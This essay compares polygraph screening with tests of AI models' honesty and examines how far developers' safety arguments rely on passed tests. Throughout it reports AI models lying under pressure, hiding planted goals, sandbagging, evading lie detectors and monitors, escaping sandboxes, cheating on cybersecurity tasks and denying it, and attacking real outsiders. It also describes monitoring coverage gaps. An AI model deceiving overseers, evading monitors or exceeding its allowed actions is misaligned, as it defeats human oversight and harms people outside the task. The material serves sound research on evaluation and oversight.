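O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, wrote that 27 years at the CIA had left him wary of the certainty that polygraphs can appear to convey. Defense One (2025) had earlier published a harsher criticism, citing the National Research Council's 2003 review as evidence that the polygraph is more theatre than fact. This goes further than the Council did, since it thought that tests about specific incidents could detect lies well above chance, though far from perfectly.

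## What a passed honesty test shows about an AI model

An honesty test checks whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, states what it has elsewhere treated as false or hides what it has done. Models also often give false answers because they have the facts wrong, but the test is not meant to detect those errors. Companies now let models write software and operate computers for long stretches with little supervision, so they want to know whether they can believe a model's account of its own work.

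Researchers mainly use three kinds of test, and a pass means something different in each.

| Test | What counts as a pass | How researchers know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure comparison | The model gives the same answer with and without a reason to lie | From its answers to neutral questions |
| Internal detector | A score computed from the model's internal activity stays below a threshold | They told the model to lie, or trained it to keep a secret |
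| Staged task | The model could cheat and hide it, but a check of its actions finds nothing | From a log of what it did |

### Asking with and without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. In each example, they gave the model a reason to say something false, then asked about the same fact three times without that pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions to check the model's consistency. A second model extracted the claim from each reply, and a program compared the claims. An answer given under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers. If it matched them, the model passed, even if the answers were wrong.

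*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this test. The model's instructions give it the job of managing a well-known family's public image. Asked directly whether one family member was convicted and imprisoned, it answers yes. When a local man asks about the rumours, it answers that there was never a conviction.

Ren and colleagues found that no model was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Among ten models they listed, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Those models are long out of date, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that few newer models have a reported score.

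A model can score well on this test and still evade many questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least on that list, but it must have dodged the question or shown no consistent belief at least a quarter of the time, and neither counts as a lie. The polygraph rules of 2006 are stricter on this point, since a person who reacts to nothing does not pass. The honesty test also does not measure lies of omission.

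People who checked 150 of the automated verdicts by hand agreed with 86 percent of them. That figure does not separate missed lies from false accusations, so it gives no false negative rate. The labels are also unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, using similar comparisons for many of them. When they had another model review the labels with full information, about a quarter changed. Some apparent lies were probably random variation, and a model playing a press officer may not be lying in any useful sense.

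### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in many layers before producing each word. A probe is a small program that detects patterns in those numbers. Researchers train it on examples they have labelled honest or dishonest, then choose a threshold, often one that flags about 1 percent of honest answers. The probe scores each answer, and an answer passes if its score is below the threshold.

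This is the closest of the three to a polygraph, and it has a similar weakness. The probe detects whatever separates the honest examples from the dishonest ones, which may not be honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier probes using 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They also built three tests, in which the true answer was the less likely one, broke a formatting instruction, or contradicted what the character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one. The researchers' own new probe passed all three, but they had also designed the tests.

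EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, reports that each of five probes did worse than guessing on at least one unfamiliar set of examples, where it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

One response is to build a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit with the same accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, which runs from 0.5 to 1. A single universal probe improved the index by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. But the larger gain depends on knowing which kind of deception to expect, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault usually doesn't know that.

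Hopkins and colleagues tried to detect lies by retraining models to answer "Did you lie?" correctly, rather than by reading activations. The accuracy index rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Detectors trained on other lies almost never identified sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 or 0.99 with no special training when the researchers asked it. Asking can therefore work surprisingly well, at least when researchers have provoked the lies and the model hasn't been trained to deny them.

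### Models with a planted secret

Polygraph researchers have hardly any confirmed spies to test, but AI researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden aim and deny it, then see whether a detector or an audit team catches it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The models had seven different secrets between them. One model fabricated academic citations on questions about AI safety. Another assumed that the user was a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender.

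A model trained to deny something may have learned only to recite the denial, in which case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore read the reasoning each model wrote before it answered, and discarded any answer whose reasoning did not clearly show the secret. They also checked whether the secret affected new tasks, for example by asking for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of two base models used the planted gender in 78 percent of these cases, and the older one did in 60 percent.

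The three detectors that did not read this reasoning did badly. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Same base models, told to lie | Models trained to hide a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on earlier work at Apollo Research | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
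| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. If that rate held in these tests, a score of 0.52 means the detector caught about 5 percent of the lies, and 0.65 means about 31 percent. A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in that reasoning.

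In a well-known 2025 result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the original Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a problem in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73 percent.

The best later result comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tried them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney's team. The accuracy index was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 for the others. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the better probes in Cooney's tests. Some of the improvement may come from easier cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor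 had recognised from the written reasoning. A simpler test, which measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie when asked, worked just as well, so it is unclear how much the probes add.

The most instructive of the eight was a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained. When its instructions said that the user was a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so, but it behaved normally when the user was described as being on the free plan. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials made to business customers but only 2 percent of those made to free users, which is about the rate at which it flagged honest answers in both settings.

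| Test | Deceptive answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Odds of deception after a pass, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original probe, corrected | 73 percent | 1 percent | 0.27 times |
| Best probe in Cooney's tests of planted secrets (estimated) | 31 percent | 1 percent | 0.70 times |
| Bird Labs model, business customer | 94 percent | 2 percent | 0.06 times |
| Bird Labs model, free user | 2 percent | 2 percent | No change |

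An auditor who questioned this model as a free user would learn nothing from a pass, although the detector is excellent when the user is a business. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has a hidden goal in its free-plan role. Ames's answer to the pitch question raised a similar doubt. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the threshold using answers they knew to be honest, which would be harder with an unfamiliar model.

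Audit teams that can use several methods also miss planted faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, and another had to work out which of them were hiding their abilities. The second team classified one model correctly, and two when it was allowed to retrain them, though five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Harmless quirks also caused false alarms. But training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, provided that the demonstration came from the right kind of task.

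Even testing a large set of models wouldn't settle the error rate, because it depends on who planted the fault and how. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Audits succeeded more often when the models were trained on documents describing the behaviour than on demonstrations of it, and stronger training against confessing made the audits harder. A developer's real model might be easier or harder to audit than any of these. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, which are ones they can confidently label deceptive or honest. The false negative rate is therefore unknown for a model that came to deceive people without anyone planning it, as it is for real spies.

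### Staged tasks

In a staged task, testers give a model a job and some opportunity to cheat. They then compare what it did with what it was allowed to do and what it reported doing, so they do not have to work out what it believes.

In July 2026 AISI published such a test of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. Someone who relied on the models' own accounts would have passed many runs in which the log showed cheating.

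The logs are good evidence, but someone has to check them for cheating. AISI used another model for this and refined that model several times. AISI warned that it might still have missed some cheating, so the published cheating rates are minimums.

AISI tested whether models would undermine research on AI safety, and neither of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 models attempted sabotage spontaneously. AISI called this its most encouraging finding but would not conclude that the models were safe, since it had tried a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the test and behaved differently. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as the earlier Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage, so passing one version of the task did not mean a model would pass another.

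Probes of a model's internal activity can help detect sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 staged jobs, some with instructions to carry out a secret second task. Their best probe scored 0.987 on the accuracy index, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the largest Qwen model, their best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the main monitor did when both were set to flag 1 percent of innocent steps. However, these agents were following instructions, and sabotage that a model starts by itself may produce different internal activity.

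Newer models also seem harder for monitors to catch. In December 2026 AISI published tests of whether models could escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, while earlier models did so in less than 15 percent of theirs. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

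### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt accordingly. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get the same result as one that always behaves well, so a pass does not show which kind of model was tested.

A staged task for an AI model works best when the model doesn't know that anyone is testing it. This is nearly the reverse of a polygraph examination, where the employee always knows it is a test and the examiner wants the employee to take it seriously.

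Anthropic reported on evaluation awareness in the system card, or safety report, that it released with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each test conversation for signs that the model had treated it as a test and let that affect a real choice. Such signs appeared in 43 percent of the conversations, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

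The score means that awareness of a test influenced some choice the model made. That choice might have been harmless, or even worse than what the model would otherwise have done, so the score doesn't mean that 43 percent of passes were false. Cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without that, nobody can say how much to discount the good results.

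Awareness of being tested sometimes goes with worse behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, but a pass under the same belief deserves less weight, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

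Testers often look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. The more a model can do without writing down its steps, the less there is for a monitor to read. One measure of this is how hard a mathematics problem the model can solve that way. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

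### How the comparison with the polygraph comes out

| | Polygraph | AI honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Known liars to practise on | Mostly volunteers in mock crimes | Models with planted secrets, as many as researchers care to build |
| Repeating the test | A few charts from someone who remembers the last session | Thousands of runs, each from the same starting point |
| Looking inside | Breathing, sweat and pulse only | Every internal number, though researchers can interpret few of them |
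| Reviewing an old result | Needs the charts, which the DIA kept for 90 days | Testers can rerun a stored copy of the model |
| Who a missed fault affects | One employee | Every copy of the model |
| Preparing the subject to pass | Coaching by a foreign service | Training that changes the model itself |

The biggest advantage of testing a model rather than a person is repetition. If a model misbehaves at random in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad run. No agency could question an employee 3,000 times. But repetition helps only if the test can reveal the fault. Thousands of conversations with the Bird Labs model as a free user would have produced thousands of worthless passes. One change to the model's instructions would have made the same detector useful. Testers therefore gain more from varying the situation than from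 repeating it, and they have to guess which variations matter.

Copying also spreads the effects of a missed fault. A polygraph that misses one spy in a workforce of 10,000 leaves the other 9,999 people no more dangerous than before, but when a test misses a fault in a model, every copy has it, and the copies may all fail in the same circumstances. Once the fault is found, though, the developer can withdraw or retrain every copy at once, whereas catching Ames could not stop a second spy at the CIA.

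Unlike a spy taking a polygraph, some AI models help build their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research group IAPS, reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the systems that evaluated those same models. It describes a risk that a misaligned model could sabotage the tests, but does not report that either model did.

An AI honesty test can be worse than a polygraph when developers use it in training. The KGB could only advise Ames to sleep well and stay calm, but a developer who rewards a model for passing a lie detector changes the model's behaviour and possibly the signals the detector measures. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tried this with 65,000 examples in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Some of the models deceived more than 85 percent of the time while evading the detector. Others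 became honest when the detector caught enough of the lies to begin with, or when training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

A pass therefore means more if the detector was not used in training. But developers may also choose between versions of a model by their test results, and after enough rounds this can favour a version that happens to pass. An outside auditor would need to know how the developer had used each test before deciding how much to trust a pass.

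## Whether a passed AI honesty test could displace other checks

No organisation appears to certify AI models as honest, so nobody can yet cite a certificate as a reason to put off other checks. But developers run honesty tests and cite the results when they argue that a model is safe enough to use. If a passed test displaces other checks, it will probably do so through those arguments.

### What developers publish

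Developers report many of these results in system cards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A risk report covers several models and estimates how dangerous they are. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt at one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. The company now issues a report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

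In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the case on misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer would find unacceptable) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this, only one of which is the results of its alignment tests. Other claims concern monitoring and blocking, which are meant to limit the damage if the tests miss something.

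As written, the argument does not let a pass replace the other checks, but its claims are less separate than they look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of the claims would fail if the first were false. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and much of the evidence for it comes from evaluations. A model that hid this ability during testing would undermine several parts of the argument at once.

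The closest thing to a written exemption is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *AI Act Documents* describes as a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their legal obligations. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark scores. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer can also be excused from publishing summaries of such a model's safety documents.

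Letting a new model version skip a full evaluation because it scores similarly to an earlier one is sensible for a minor update, since fully evaluating every small change would waste the evaluators' time. But similar scores are weak evidence if the new version has become better at recognising tests. A similar rule spared Ames a further polygraph because he had taken one since 1985, although here one model's evaluation can exempt a different model from a full evaluation. The rule allows an earlier evaluation to replace a new one, but that does not mean a developer has used it to avoid an evaluation that would have found a fault.

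### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In the four reviews below, it accepted the company's conclusion but objected to something important in the argument for it.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Some misaligned reasoning might not show up in the evaluations |
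| May 2026 | Models automating research | Very low | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Low | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
| November 2026 | Models automating research | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR (2025) objected that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making it obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised them as tests.

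The May review is a clear example of a sound conclusion resting on poor evidence, though it was not about honesty. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of information that had come out since, including METR's own evaluations.

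The October review is the most relevant to a passed honesty test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

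If Anthropic would have reported "low" whether the risk was low or high, its report provides little information, like a passed test with a likelihood ratio near 1. METR's own reason for agreeing is better, but it will stop applying as the models become more capable. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed could be wrongly reassured about a later model.

Outsiders also can't check all of the reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, missing from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

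Anthropic gave METR much more access for the two November 2026 documents. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models had plausibly crossed a threshold meant to give early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep information from competitors. That may be a good reason, but like an official who gets a polygraph examiner's finding without the charts, readers have METR's conclusions without most of the key evidence behind them.

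In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, doubts that anyone is ready to verify safety claims. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. A certificate published without the underlying evidence would not let them do this.

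Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has itself disclosed the ties. Its reviews are critical enough that they are hard to call a rubber stamp, but Gyges is right that a critical review does not by itself stop a developer from using a model.

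### The three effects from the Ames case

Investigators delayed other checks on Ames until his polygraph, gave less weight to evidence against him after he passed, and exempted him from a further test. Each of these could also happen with an AI model's honesty test.

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying another check until an honesty test was over. The documented failure is instead that checks were missing during the tests themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A contractor's test environment that was supposed to be sealed was connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on that one barrier. For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

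The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI did the same in the July test in which Mythos 5 targeted outsiders, and it also allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Testing can therefore weaken other protections before it produces a result anyone could trust.

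There is better evidence of people dismissing warnings. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The security officer who saw no counterintelligence significance in the findings about Ames behaved similarly. But Anthropic did not say that a good test result had influenced the reviewers, who were judging environments rather than models.

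The company also played down the July break-ins in a letter to Congress, blaming the faulty set-up more than the models' goals, and later backed away from that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes the episode from another critic's list and includes Amodei's reply that the company could have handled it better. Nobody has shown that earlier alignment tests influenced the letter, and a company has other reasons to play down an embarrassing incident.

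According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, largely because of the British incident. Anthropic acknowledged, however, that its formal argument probably still supported "very low". Unlike in the Ames case, new evidence counted for more than a favourable assessment.

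Anthropic monitored some uses of its models far less than others. The blogger listed the share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors examined. The last column gives the number of harmful actions a model would have to take before there was a 95 percent chance that a monitor examined at least one, assuming random sampling.

| Internal traffic | Share examined | Harmful actions needed |
|---|---|---|
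| Reasoning-mode output from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25 percent | 11 |
| Other reasoning-mode output involving tools | 5 percent | 59 |
| Other traffic involving tools | 0.2 percent | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02 percent, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

Even then, the monitor would have to recognise the action as harmful. The rates depend on the type of traffic, and the blogger does not mention any model getting a lower rate for passing a test. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

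Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

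During a larger gap, from May 2025 until April 2026, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models whose filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no worrying misuse, but it downgraded part of its February risk assessment, which had relied on a safeguard that nobody had noticed was not working.

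All of these lapses weakened independent checks, and the public accounts attribute them to misconfiguration, old instructions and overload, not to a passed honesty test. This is limited evidence against displacement. In the Ames case, it took a Senate inquiry with access to the people involved to link the passed polygraph to the neglect of evidence, and companies seldom publish that kind of account of their own decisions.

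The prediction that developers will rely on favourable results comes mostly from critics. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or get around a risk threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks they have made mostly good release decisions so far.

OpenAI shelved a planned model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The tests added a barrier in this case, and the decision shows that a commercial developer will sometimes accept a costly result. But because the model failed, the case doesn't show whether people would drop other checks after a pass.

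Some people who build the tests are cautious about them too. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for reading a model's internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a warning helps, but in 1994 people relied heavily on the polygraph despite similar doubts.

### Why a developer might rely on a pass

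Checking models properly takes a lot of work. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the monitors flagged. CIA examiners were under similar pressure in the 1980s, and a long queue gives a reviewer a reason to accept the first innocent explanation.

Anthropic responded by freezing changes to those environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. After the July incidents it stopped its higher-risk training for several weeks. A company under pressure to release its next model would save a great deal if a good score could justify skipping such work.

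Developers also choose and run many of the tests on their own models. The CIA tested its own staff, but it gained nothing from passing a spy, whereas a developer can start selling a model sooner if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer can adjust it or try a different test. Cotra notes that outsiders struggle to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the benchmarks.

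Developers have reasons to look for faults. A serious incident can cost them customers and invite regulation, and their own staff use the models every day. Anthropic has also disclosed much that it could have withheld, which is why Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thought somewhat better of the company after reading its August report. These incentives probably work best for faults that would soon become obvious. They are weaker when a competitor is about to launch something and the fault might stay hidden until after release.

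### Using a test to direct scrutiny

Checking less after a pass is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 suspicious records of model activity a week by hand, out of an enormous number, so they need a way to choose which ones to read.

Suppose a detector as good as the corrected Apollo probe screens 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive. It would flag 73 deceptive transcripts and 999 honest ones. If researchers read 50 transcripts a week at random, they would find a deceptive one about every 20 weeks. If they read 50 of the flagged transcripts a week instead, they would find three or four deceptive ones every week.

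That is a very large gain, and a developer who refused to use the detector for fear of relying on it would catch much less. But the other 27 deceptive transcripts passed, and nobody will read them if all 50 places go to flagged ones. Setting aside a few places for transcripts that passed doesn't help much, because researchers who read ten a week, chosen at random, would need about seven years on average to come across one of the 27.

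People can use a good detector to choose which transcripts to read, but protections that don't depend on anyone reading transcripts should stay in place for everything that passes. For example, limits on what an agent can delete work the same way regardless of the detector's result.

### Safeguards taken from the spy cases

A developer could report the test's miss rate alongside each pass, estimating it by running the test on models with known faults. Anthropic deliberately created one such model by training it on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or were vulnerable to it. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the ordinary models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

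This makes the ordinary models' results more meaningful, because the simulations could evidently expose at least one kind of bad model. It requires training an extra model, and a miss rate measured this way applies only to similar faults. People can also probe a monitoring system directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

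Deciding on the other checks before anyone knows the test result would have helped with Ames, whose bank records should have been reviewed regardless of his polygraph. Anthropic has adopted parts of this approach for testing. It asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to confirm beforehand that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and monitor every run as it happens. It also required every repaired training environment to pass a new review before returning to use. Requiring these checks causes delays, even for models that turn out to be harmless, and works only if the developer is willing to keep to the rule when a release is due.

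Keeping some reviewers unaware of the test result would stop it from influencing their judgement, as expectations may have done with Ames's charts. No well-known review of an AI model has worked this way. METR's usual procedure is nearly the opposite, since its reviewers start from the company's argument and conclusion. A blind review would need separate access to the model and would repeat much of the work, and it would be hard to keep reviewers from hearing about a famous model's test scores. An easier option would be for reviewers to write down their own estimate of the risk before they read the developer's. The experiments on algorithmic advice suggest that this would make them harder to sway.

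Anthropic's regular reports come closest to giving a result an expiry date, and the change from "very low" to "low" suggests that repeating the assessment is worthwhile. But the August report described the models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, when the assessment was more than three months old. A pass should probably also lapse when a developer retrains a model or gives it new powers. Repeating assessments takes staff, which the CIA lacked for its polygraph schedule, and a 186-page report several times a year is a lot of work for both the developer and its reviewers.

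The last safeguard is to audit a random share of models or uses that have passed. Monitoring a sample of traffic is a partial version of this. Anthropic also ran a much larger search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, though only after outside events prompted it, and reported three break-ins. The next month, while gathering transcripts for METR, it realised that it had missed some, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

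The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. Finding them again was a useful but weak check on the search, since its designers knew what those cases looked like. Searching on this scale takes a lot of computing, and this search relied on one of the company's own models to judge the others. An outside team could investigate a few randomly chosen models more independently, but each investigation might take months, and few people are qualified to do it.
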